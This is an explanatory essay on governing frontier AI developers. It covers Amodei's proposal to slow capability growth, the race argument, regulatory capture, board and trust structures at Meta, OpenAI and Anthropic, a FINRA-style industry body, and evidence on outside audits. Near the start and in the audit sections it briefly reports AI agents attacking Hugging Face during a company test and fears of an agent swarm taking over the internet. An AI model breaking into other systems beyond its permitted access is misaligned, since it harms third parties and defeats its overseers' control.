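In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei called for slower progress in what models can do, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought the 2023 proposal had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, but he argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He proposed embedded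 evaluators at every frontier company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments.

Altman agreed, and so did Musk. But Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a company's own test.

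President Trump refused the next day. He accepted that some regulation was necessary but wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He then called the concerns "a hoax" in a phone call with Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, The Straits Times reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

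By November, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei was asking for legislation with audits and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. He still considered a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

### The competition argument

Company leaders often say that slowing down would be safer if everyone did it, but that no company can afford to do it alone. In steps, the argument runs:

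1. If a careful company stops, its rivals will carry on at about the same speed.
2. Those rivals are less careful, or are in China.
3. AI will turn out safer if a careful company stays at the front.
4. So the careful company should keep going.

The first premise is plausible for a company in the middle of the field but doubtful for a leader. Amodei wants action against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Rivals that depend on it would have less to copy if the leader stopped. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but he defends Anthropic's position by claiming that rivals copy its safety practices, especially when job candidates tell them why they chose Anthropic. If so, rivals probably respond to its speed too. Zvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is drawing other companies into the race as well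 as towards better practices.

The second premise has some support, since xAI and China's DeepSeek both got an F from the Future of Life Institute. But Anthropic's C+ hardly justifies continuing, and every company can tell itself that the others are worse. If Pachocki is right that nobody can yet control these systems well enough, it also matters less which company builds them.

Whether China would overtake the United States depends on how long the slowdown lasts and how large the lead is. If American companies worked at half speed for 12 months, they would lose six months of progress. An eight-month lead would survive that, but not two years at half speed. Estimates of the lead depend on what people measure. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei put China several years behind in its ability to make frontier chips in quantity, and he wants to keep restricting its access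 to them. But a lead in chips doesn't guarantee an equal lead in models. Trump's remark also assumes that the winner can control what it has built.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. The table shows invented payoffs for one company, whose rival faces the same choice.

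| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

Each company gets 1 more by racing than by slowing down, whatever its rival does. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. A penalty of 2 for racing would reduce the bottom row to 2 and 0, making slowing down the better choice in both columns. If the companies are in this situation, the competition argument supports a rule that binds all of them.

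Perhaps the leaders fear a disaster enough to value a joint slowdown at 5. Each company would then prefer to slow down if it were sure its rival would too. Proof that the rival was slowing down might be enough to get each company to do the same, without a penalty, which would explain why Amodei put embedded evaluators first.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, told the companies they didn't need anyone's permission to slow down. OpenAI's pauses partly support his point, though they were too short to give a rival much chance of catching up.

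### What misplaced distrust would cost

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei's company sells AI, so his forecast deserves less weight, but delay could still do great harm.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent 5% of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 3 million more deaths. If the delay also made a catastrophe that would kill a billion people less likely by half a percentage point, it would save 5 million lives on average, but a reduction of 0.2 points would save only 2 million. Nobody knows the real numbers. But doctors and biologists could keep using existing models during a slowdown, so the benefits would probably arrive less than a year late.

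Sacks predicted that requiring approval for models before release would create queues and let China win the AI race. He called one such proposal a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans wait for driving licences. He also compared it with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which he said takes years to approve a product (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). Most of those years go into clinical trials, and the FDA's own review of a new drug usually takes about a year or less. Still, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that a stricter 1962 drug law had more than halved the number of new medicines. But in the early 1960s an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, spared many American children severe birth defects by refusing to approve thalidomide. An AI regulator could delay a useful model or approve a harmful one, and people would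 notice a harmful release more readily than a cure that arrived late.

### Whether regulation protects the incumbents

Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could ruin them. But regulation can favor large companies because, as Mark Zuckerberg explained in 2018, they have the resources to comply with more rules and a new company may not. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned that AI companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat" (Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). After Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rivals could discuss safety, Ferguson said that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption set off "all of my alarm bells" (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust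 exemptions*).

There is good evidence that rules can protect large companies from competition. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers and the market became more concentrated. Townhall argues that audits would have a similar effect because they cost a small company about as much as a large one. A $10 million audit would take 0.02% of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% at one that earns $100 million.

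Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark reply that the rules can exempt small companies. The EU's privacy law covers businesses of almost every size, but the heaviest duties in California's SB 53 fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The same audit would cost a company that size at most 2% of its revenue. A start-up competing at the frontier also has to pay for training, which costs far more than an audit. Ferguson himself said in August that competition between developers was "pretty ferocious" and that he saw the larger risks in chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

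The reply works well against the objection about the cost of audits, but less well against the objection to approval before release, because months of waiting could ruin a start-up even if it could easily afford the fee. It doesn't remove the suspicion about an antitrust waiver either. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that companies could discuss safety without a waiver, and several antitrust experts agreed. Agreeing on how fast to develop products is riskier, and plaintiffs have already sued over it, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports. If the law limited the pace of development, companies wouldn't have to agree on a limit among themselves.

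Large companies can also lobby for weak rules. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* criticises a bill that Anthropic drafted and showed to several congressional offices. The bill would have overridden some state laws on AI safety in return for a federal standard that Zvi considered too weak. Anthropic answered that states would keep their laws on children, whistleblowers and liability, and promised to revise the draft. The bill is a good reason not to let the companies write the law, although it would not have been a "moat" against smaller competitors, because it would have helped small developers as well as large ones.

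### Building AI and supervising it

If every alternative is worse, the public may be right to let a company build powerful AI, but that does not mean the company should work unsupervised. Most people want someone outside the manufacturer to check airliners, even though few want the government to build them. The main objection to a government-run project is that it would give the state control of the technology, which is a much weaker objection to a government that only inspects. Inspectors can fail too, as bank supervisors did, but unless leaving companies alone has a better record, their failures are a reason to design inspection better.

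Some opponents of new AI regulation accept outside checks under existing law. Ferguson opened an investigation of several AI companies, and he and Trump have both promised to enforce the laws already in place. Sacks reminded the companies of their "massive product-liability exposure". Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, calls self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and wants Congress to act, ABC News reports. She and Ferguson therefore disagree more about whether the country needs new rules than about whether companies should answer to anyone outside. Existing law mostly acts after the damage is done, which may be good enough for a misleading advertisement but not for a pandemic. In the September accord, the White House and the six companies said only that it might make sense "over time" to turn their commitments into law.

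## Company boards, founding charters and industry self-regulation

A company's directors can normally dismiss its chief executive, so in principle they could stop one who wanted to release a dangerous model. Whether they would succeed depends largely on who elects them and how much they know about the company's work. Whitehead, in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*, points out that most of the banks that failed in the financial crisis met the criteria for good governance on paper. Boards' past conduct is therefore better evidence of how they would act than the powers their charters give them.

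### Founder control at Meta

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, while ordinary shares carry one. He owns roughly 14% of the company's shares but has roughly 62% of the votes, so he can choose the directors who are supposed to supervise him. In 2019 about two-thirds of the votes cast by outside investors supported a proposal for an independent chairman, but it failed because Zuckerberg opposed it. Meta also spent years resisting shareholder activists who tried to raise child safety at its annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

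Elon Musk has a similar majority at SpaceX, which now owns xAI. At Google's parent company, Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes, so they could replace the chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

Meta has given outsiders the final say on some decisions. In 2020 it set up the Oversight Board, a panel of about 20 lawyers, journalists, former politicians and others, which Meta funds through a trust. A user who has lost an appeal to Meta can ask the board to decide whether a post should stay up, and Meta can refer cases too. Meta has promised to follow the ruling unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to publicly but can reject.

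Meta's Oversight Board has overruled the company many times on individual posts. In 2021 it ruled that Meta could not suspend Donald Trump indefinitely, and Meta changed the suspension to two years. In 2023 the board ruled against a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and it recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

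Most of the Oversight Board's information comes from Meta. When Facebook referred Trump's case, it did not mention cross-check, a programme that spared prominent users from normal enforcement. Documents leaked by Frances Haugen showed how large the programme was, and the board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming. The board also has no authority over how Meta designs its products, so it could not have stopped Instagram from recommending teenagers to adult strangers, and it can't stop Meta from releasing an AI model.

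### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors had much more formal power. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that the nonprofit's board kept control when it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and that the directors had no duty to increase investors' profits. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

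After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to go. Many held shares they expected to sell soon, at a valuation of more than $80 billion, but money was probably not their only motive. The directors never explained clearly what Altman had done, so the staff had little reason to take their side. Altman returned after five days, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, left the board. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but a board can't run an AI company whose staff have gone to a competitor.

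In *The Economist* in May 2024, Toner, a researcher on AI policy, and McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, concluded from this that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and they asked governments to regulate AI companies. They had once thought that OpenAI's structure might allow it to govern itself. Senior managers then told the board of serious concerns about Altman's honesty and his treatment of staff, the board removed him, and investors and employees reversed its decision. In a podcast that month, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

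Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, replied for OpenAI. They cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. The review found that Altman's dismissal followed a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Taylor and Summers added that they had found Altman forthcoming. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers reached their findings.

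The reply undermines the popular story that the board was trying to stop a dangerous product. But most of Toner and McCauley's argument still holds, because a board that tried to remove a chief executive over safety would face the same investors and employees, with the same money at stake. Still, they draw a broad conclusion from a single badly prepared dismissal. A board that had gathered its evidence and explained its reasons to the staff might have won. The information problem is harder to fix, because part-time directors learn most of what they know from the executives they supervise.

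### OpenAI's structure since October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove its directors, and so indirectly its chief executive. But the two boards share many members, as Whitehead notes, so the foundation's directors would often be overruling themselves if they overruled the company's board. Many of these shared members joined after Altman's return.

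The foundation also has a safety committee that can order OpenAI to hold back a model. This power is unusually direct, but the committee is not publicly known to have used it against Altman's wishes. OpenAI presented the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra as the company's own. When the structure took effect, the committee's chair was Zico Kolter, co-founder of Gray Swan, who did not have a vote on the company's own board.

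A stock market listing could change OpenAI's structure again. The company filed confidential paperwork for one in June 2026, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork For IPO* (2026) reports. The structure rests partly on an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) expects OpenAI to ask them to modify the agreement if investors dislike the terms. The courts have settled little. Musk sued to undo the conversion to a for-profit business, but a judge dismissed the case in May after a jury found that he had filed it too late.

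### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the advantage of this structure with Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have violated their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run the company. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered the public.

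Directors of a public benefit corporation can consider the public's interests, but it is hard to make them do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to consider the public, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A hospital harmed by one of Anthropic's models could not sue on this basis unless it owned enough shares. Courts will usually accept any informed and disinterested decision that a reasonable person could have made.

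Anthropic therefore added a second body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company's performance. The trust elects some of the directors. At the end of 2023 it had chosen one of five, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and Anthropic planned for it to choose a majority. The company filed its public prospectus on October 26, 2026, and listed on Nasdaq on November 19. The prospectus describes a board of seven:

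| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust |
| Three | The other shareholders, with 50.1% of the votes in the founders' hands |
| One | The trust nominates someone, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent |

Anthropic describes this as a majority for the trust, though the trust controls only three seats by itself. It cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it would need four directors to vote against him. The fourth would be someone the founders had elected or accepted. Once in office, that director could still side with the trust, and the founders' committee could not remove them on its own.

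*Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) describes Founder LLC, the company that holds the founders' votes. It has a single special share that always carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to use that share, so Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, need only two other founders to agree with them. The seven together own about 10% of Anthropic (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Daniela Amodei also sits on the committee that must approve the seventh director. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to give that approval, but it exempts companies under one party's control, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust (The Standard, *Who controls powerful AI?*, 2026).

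Power is still less concentrated at Anthropic than at Meta, because Amodei can lose a vote if four co-founders oppose him. But the co-founders have worked together for years and left OpenAI as a group. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees get votes on such matters roughly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The trust gains power once enough founders leave, which may be too late if the most dangerous decisions come in the next few years.

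After Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's top lawyer, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken to the company about the design of its trust, thought it could, according to TheWrap. If Israel was right, customers gained stability, but the public had a weaker check on Anthropic's chief executive than OpenAI's nonprofit board once seemed to provide.

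The trust has never publicly overruled Amodei. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and outsiders can't tell whether the trustees agreed or lacked the power to stop it. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over safety and not to bend to business pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Ordinary shareholders can't force him to break that promise, since they can't outvote the founders. But Anthropic's employees now own publicly traded shares, and employees with valuable shares helped defeat OpenAI's board. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens but doesn't remove their own motive to protect the share price.

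Going public may help outsiders most by giving them more information. Gadinis expects investors to ask many questions that Anthropic will have to answer, partly because of securities law.

### How FINRA compels its members

Even a board that can restrain its own company can't restrain its rivals, so some proposals would give that power to an industry-wide body. AI already has an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members fund safety research and share information about threats. Every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to it, according to *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare. But the Forum cannot order a member to test a model or delay a release, and any member that dislikes its advice can leave.

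Federal law requires every American firm that trades securities for the public to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), so a firm cannot leave without giving up that business. FINRA is a private organisation that the brokerage industry pays for, with a budget of about $1.3 billion. Its board drafts rules and sends them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Substantial changes need the SEC's approval after a period for public comment, which often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. FINRA examines firms to check that they follow the rules, and it can fine, suspend or permanently bar those that don't. Firms can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

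Thomas wants Congress to establish a similar body for AI, a proposal he developed further in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models, would form the core of a new supervising agency.

| | Frontier Model Forum | FINRA | Thomas's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Nobody | Brokers | American developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations |
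| Members | Most major American developers | More than 3,000 | Perhaps a dozen |
| Who approves the rules | It has no binding rules | The SEC | The new agency |
| Penalties | None | Fines, suspensions and bars | Extra tests and monitoring, with large fines and suspensions mainly left to the agency |

Suppose a model scores above a set level on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer would have to run further tests and submit the results. If the results were poor, it would have to add safeguards or withhold the model. If it released the model anyway, the industry body could suspend it, and the agency could go to court if the body did nothing. The same rule would apply to every member, so a careful company would not lose customers to one that skipped the tests. This addresses the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge, at least with respect to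 American competitors.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a body modelled on FINRA, and Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to draft a White House plan for one under the SEC (Fortune (2026)). Claims Journal (2026) noted that the plan did not make clear what tests it would require or who would pay for them. The White House accord that companies signed in September calls for them to set up board committees but does not require any company to join any organisation.

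### Capture, small numbers and FINRA's record

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a danger when the industry helps to run the regulator. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, so the industry needs to win over only two public governors for a majority. Thomas proposes a similar margin. He would also require each new independent governor to have the support of most of the industry governors and most of the independent ones. He intends this to select people whom companies respect, but it would also let the companies keep out their sharpest critics. His better safeguard would let the agency set a deadline for a rule and write the rule itself if the industry's version is inadequate.

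The National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, offers a warning that a self-regulator may not catch members who avoid competing with each other. In 1994, when share prices moved in eighths of a dollar, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 large Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted odd eighths, such as $20⅛. The gap between the buying and selling price was therefore at least 25 cents when it could have been 12.5, and investors paid the difference. The association was supposed to police these dealers, but it was the two economists who exposed the practice, using price data. Dealers in several of the biggest stocks began using odd eighths within days of the news coverage. The SEC later made the association put more members of the public on its board.

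AI developers are fewer than those dealers, and they own parts of each other. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and both Microsoft and Google invested in Anthropic. These investments connect all four founders of the Frontier Model Forum. Thomas first suggested giving each company a seat, but he would now have members elect the industry governors. He counts on the independent governors to resist blocs of connected companies.

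He also argues that frontier developers would be easier to oversee because there are few of them, whereas Bernie Madoff could hide his fraud among thousands of brokers. This is only partly convincing. FINRA and its predecessor examined Madoff's brokerage firm for years, but the fraud was in his investment advice business, which FINRA said it had no authority to inspect. The SEC had that authority but missed the fraud despite detailed warnings from an analyst, Harry Markopolos. The failure had more to do with where inspectors looked than with how many firms they had to watch. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Google's version of the AI proposal would have developers submit models up to 30 days before release. That would not have covered internal tests like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. Thomas's version is better here because auditors would also examine how companies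 train models and use them internally.

Having only a few companies also makes punishment harder. When FINRA expels a broker, customers can choose from thousands of others. Suspending one of the two or three best AI models could disrupt hospitals and banks that depend on it, so a regulator might hesitate, as governments do with large banks. But Anthropic's temporary withdrawal of its newest models under the export ban showed that a suspension is possible. The law may also slow such penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body needs government supervision to use that much power.

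FINRA's everyday record is mixed. It registered the advisers in Egan and colleagues' study and published their misconduct records, but many of those who lost their jobs over misconduct soon found new ones in the industry. FINRA might still be better than the SEC alone, since nobody knows how brokers would have behaved without it. Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give an ordinary government regulator the same advantages, including salaries of around $1 million for engineers, but he doubts it ever would. He also argues that politicians would find a private board harder to control, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

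The American nuclear industry may be a closer comparison than brokerage, because it is small and one company's accident can ruin the others. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the directors of the company that owned the plant a damning report on its management. Early in 1988 the president resigned and the chief executive announced that he would retire early.

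## Outside audits and inspectors

An outside audit is evidence about a company only if a badly run company would probably fail it. If careful and careless developers would both pass, the public knows no more after the audit than it did before. Whether an auditor could easily have written a bad report depends mostly on five things:

- who chooses and pays the auditor;
- who sets the criteria;
- what the auditor can see;
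- who reads the report;
- what happens after a bad result.

An auditor that depends on a client's fees has a reason to overlook the client's problems. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron collapsed in 2001, and it turned out to have kept huge debts off its accounts. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis.

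A company that writes its own criteria can pass an audit by setting weak ones. For example, a developer might promise in its safety framework to review its agents' activity every month. An auditor could truthfully confirm that the reviews take place, even though they are too infrequent to stop an agent that could break into another company in an afternoon.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine the whole company, not only the models it sells. They want auditors to interview staff and to see how a company trains its models, how it uses them internally and how its managers make decisions about safety. The attack on Hugging Face supports their argument, because inspecting the public version of ChatGPT would not have revealed the danger.

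Managers can easily bury a report that only they read, but publishing all of it could give away trade secrets or show hackers where the weaknesses are. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a shorter version for everyone else.

Even an honest report changes little if nobody has to act on it. A regulator could penalise the company, an insurer could refuse to cover it, or a government could stop buying its products.

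### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that these arrangements matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 a court order has required heavily polluting plants there to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. On paper, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, they could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike them off for false reports.

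Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that should have cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile factory. At that price, some auditors probably skipped measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants, most of them textile factories. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed four things there for two years:

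- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the result.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more.

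The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers checked a sample of those plants too, so what auditors reported could be compared with what they should have found.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Chance that a passing reading was really within the limit | 66% | 92% |

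The last row follows from the first two if auditors never failed a reading that should have passed. Under the old system, a passing result raised the chance that a reading was really within the limit by ten percentage points, from 56% to 66%. Under the new system, a pass was much better evidence, raising the chance by 30 points.

Auditors in the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the back-checks put the figure at 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough for a plant to appear legal but not low enough to raise suspicion.

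Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new system. Their honesty therefore depended heavily on who paid them and whether anyone checked their work. This supports critics who blame corporate misconduct more on incentives than on unusually bad people.

Plants in the new system responded by polluting less, and about six months after the last audits their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which probably improved most because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the electricity or water of about one plant in ten. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty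 plants in the old system, and limiting their influence reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped, because auditors reported noticeably more pollution as soon as the payments began. They also argue that the changes depended on each other. For example, if nobody checks the readings, a plant can still bribe an auditor it did not choose. Some false reporting continued under the new system.

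3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* describes how the researchers took their findings to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

A textile factory is very different from an AI company, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. But the conflict of interest they studied is much the same wherever a company hires its own auditor. The back-checks are harder to copy because they depended on a legal limit in milligrams and a chimney that a second engineer could measure a week later, and AI safety has few measurements like that.

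### Facebook's privacy assessments

Facebook's privacy assessments had several of the weaknesses of Gujarat's old system. In 2012 Facebook settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under a consent order that required an outside professional to assess its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, subject to the FTC's approval, and paid for its work.

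PwC's report on the two years from February 2015 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. Facebook learned during that period, in December 2015, that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data.

PwC judged Facebook against the company's own description of its privacy programme. Facebook had to give the FTC reports after the first one only on request, and the public did not see even a redacted copy of this one until April 2018, a month after the scandal broke. The privacy lawyer Megan Gray pointed out that year that such assessments were not audits in the usual sense, because they could rest largely on what the company's managers said. PwC may have done what the order required, since checking that a company has certain controls is different from looking for stolen data.

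In its 2019 settlement with Facebook, the FTC gained the power to remove the assessor as well as approve it, and the assessor now had to gather and test its own evidence instead of relying mainly on managers' statements. In 2023 the FTC said that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy programme. This is much weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, because the programme itself had also changed, but it supports the same conclusion.

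### Access that a company can withdraw

Researchers and journalists, as well as auditors, can check a company if they can get the data. Researchers at New York University asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook suspended the researchers' accounts in August 2021. It said it was protecting people's privacy, as required by its settlement with the FTC over its own privacy failures. Samuel Levine, an FTC official, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research.

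Researchers relied on Twitter's free data and Meta's CrowdTangle until the companies withdrew them. CrowdTangle showed which posts were spreading fastest, and journalists used it to follow misinformation. Its replacement is open to approved academics and nonprofits, but not to most newsrooms.

The European Union has made some of this access a legal right. Its Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to ask a national regulator to approve a project, and if the regulator agrees, the platform must supply data that the public cannot see. Platforms must also let qualified researchers collect public data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such research.

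The act also requires a yearly audit. Auditors have a right of access to the platform's data and premises, and the platform must publish their report and respond to any criticism within a month. These rules set stronger requirements for criteria, access and publication than Facebook's 2012 order did. But the platform still chooses and pays its auditor. To limit this conflict of interest, the act excludes firms that recently sold the platform related services and allows the same auditor for at most ten years in a row. Gujarat had a three-year limit, and its auditors still filed false reports.

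The act was not designed to check how a company trains an AI model. Outsiders have about as little access to an American developer's training runs as they had to Facebook's data in 2021.

### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed on September 29, 2026 promises outside checks on AI developers. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of its text, which lists four "layers of controls and audits":

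1. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and ensures that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether it works.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

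The accord usefully covers training as well as finished products. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, links its wording about breaking into other systems to recent incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It is also better for an auditor to report to a board committee than to the managers whose work the report criticises, though the committee's value at Meta is doubtful while Zuckerberg controls the election of directors.

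The accord is weakest on audit criteria. Auditors must assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Poor controls that work as planned would pass, much as Facebook's privacy programme did. The companies also promise to meet and agree on standards, so they will write any common criteria themselves. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the document names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

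MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reports that breaching the accord carries no consequences. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, complained that companies could "define what counts as safety". Zuckerberg called the accord "a start".

White House officials met the companies on December 3 and announced some deadlines, which Reuters reported:

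| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for having minimum standards to audit against. An auditor who starts early might help write those standards and later have to judge how well they work.

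Avani Desai, the chief executive of the auditing firm Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not say who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could keep the promise with a thorough investigation, and another with a narrow review by a firm that had helped design its controls. A customer who saw only that both had passed would not know which had been examined thoroughly.

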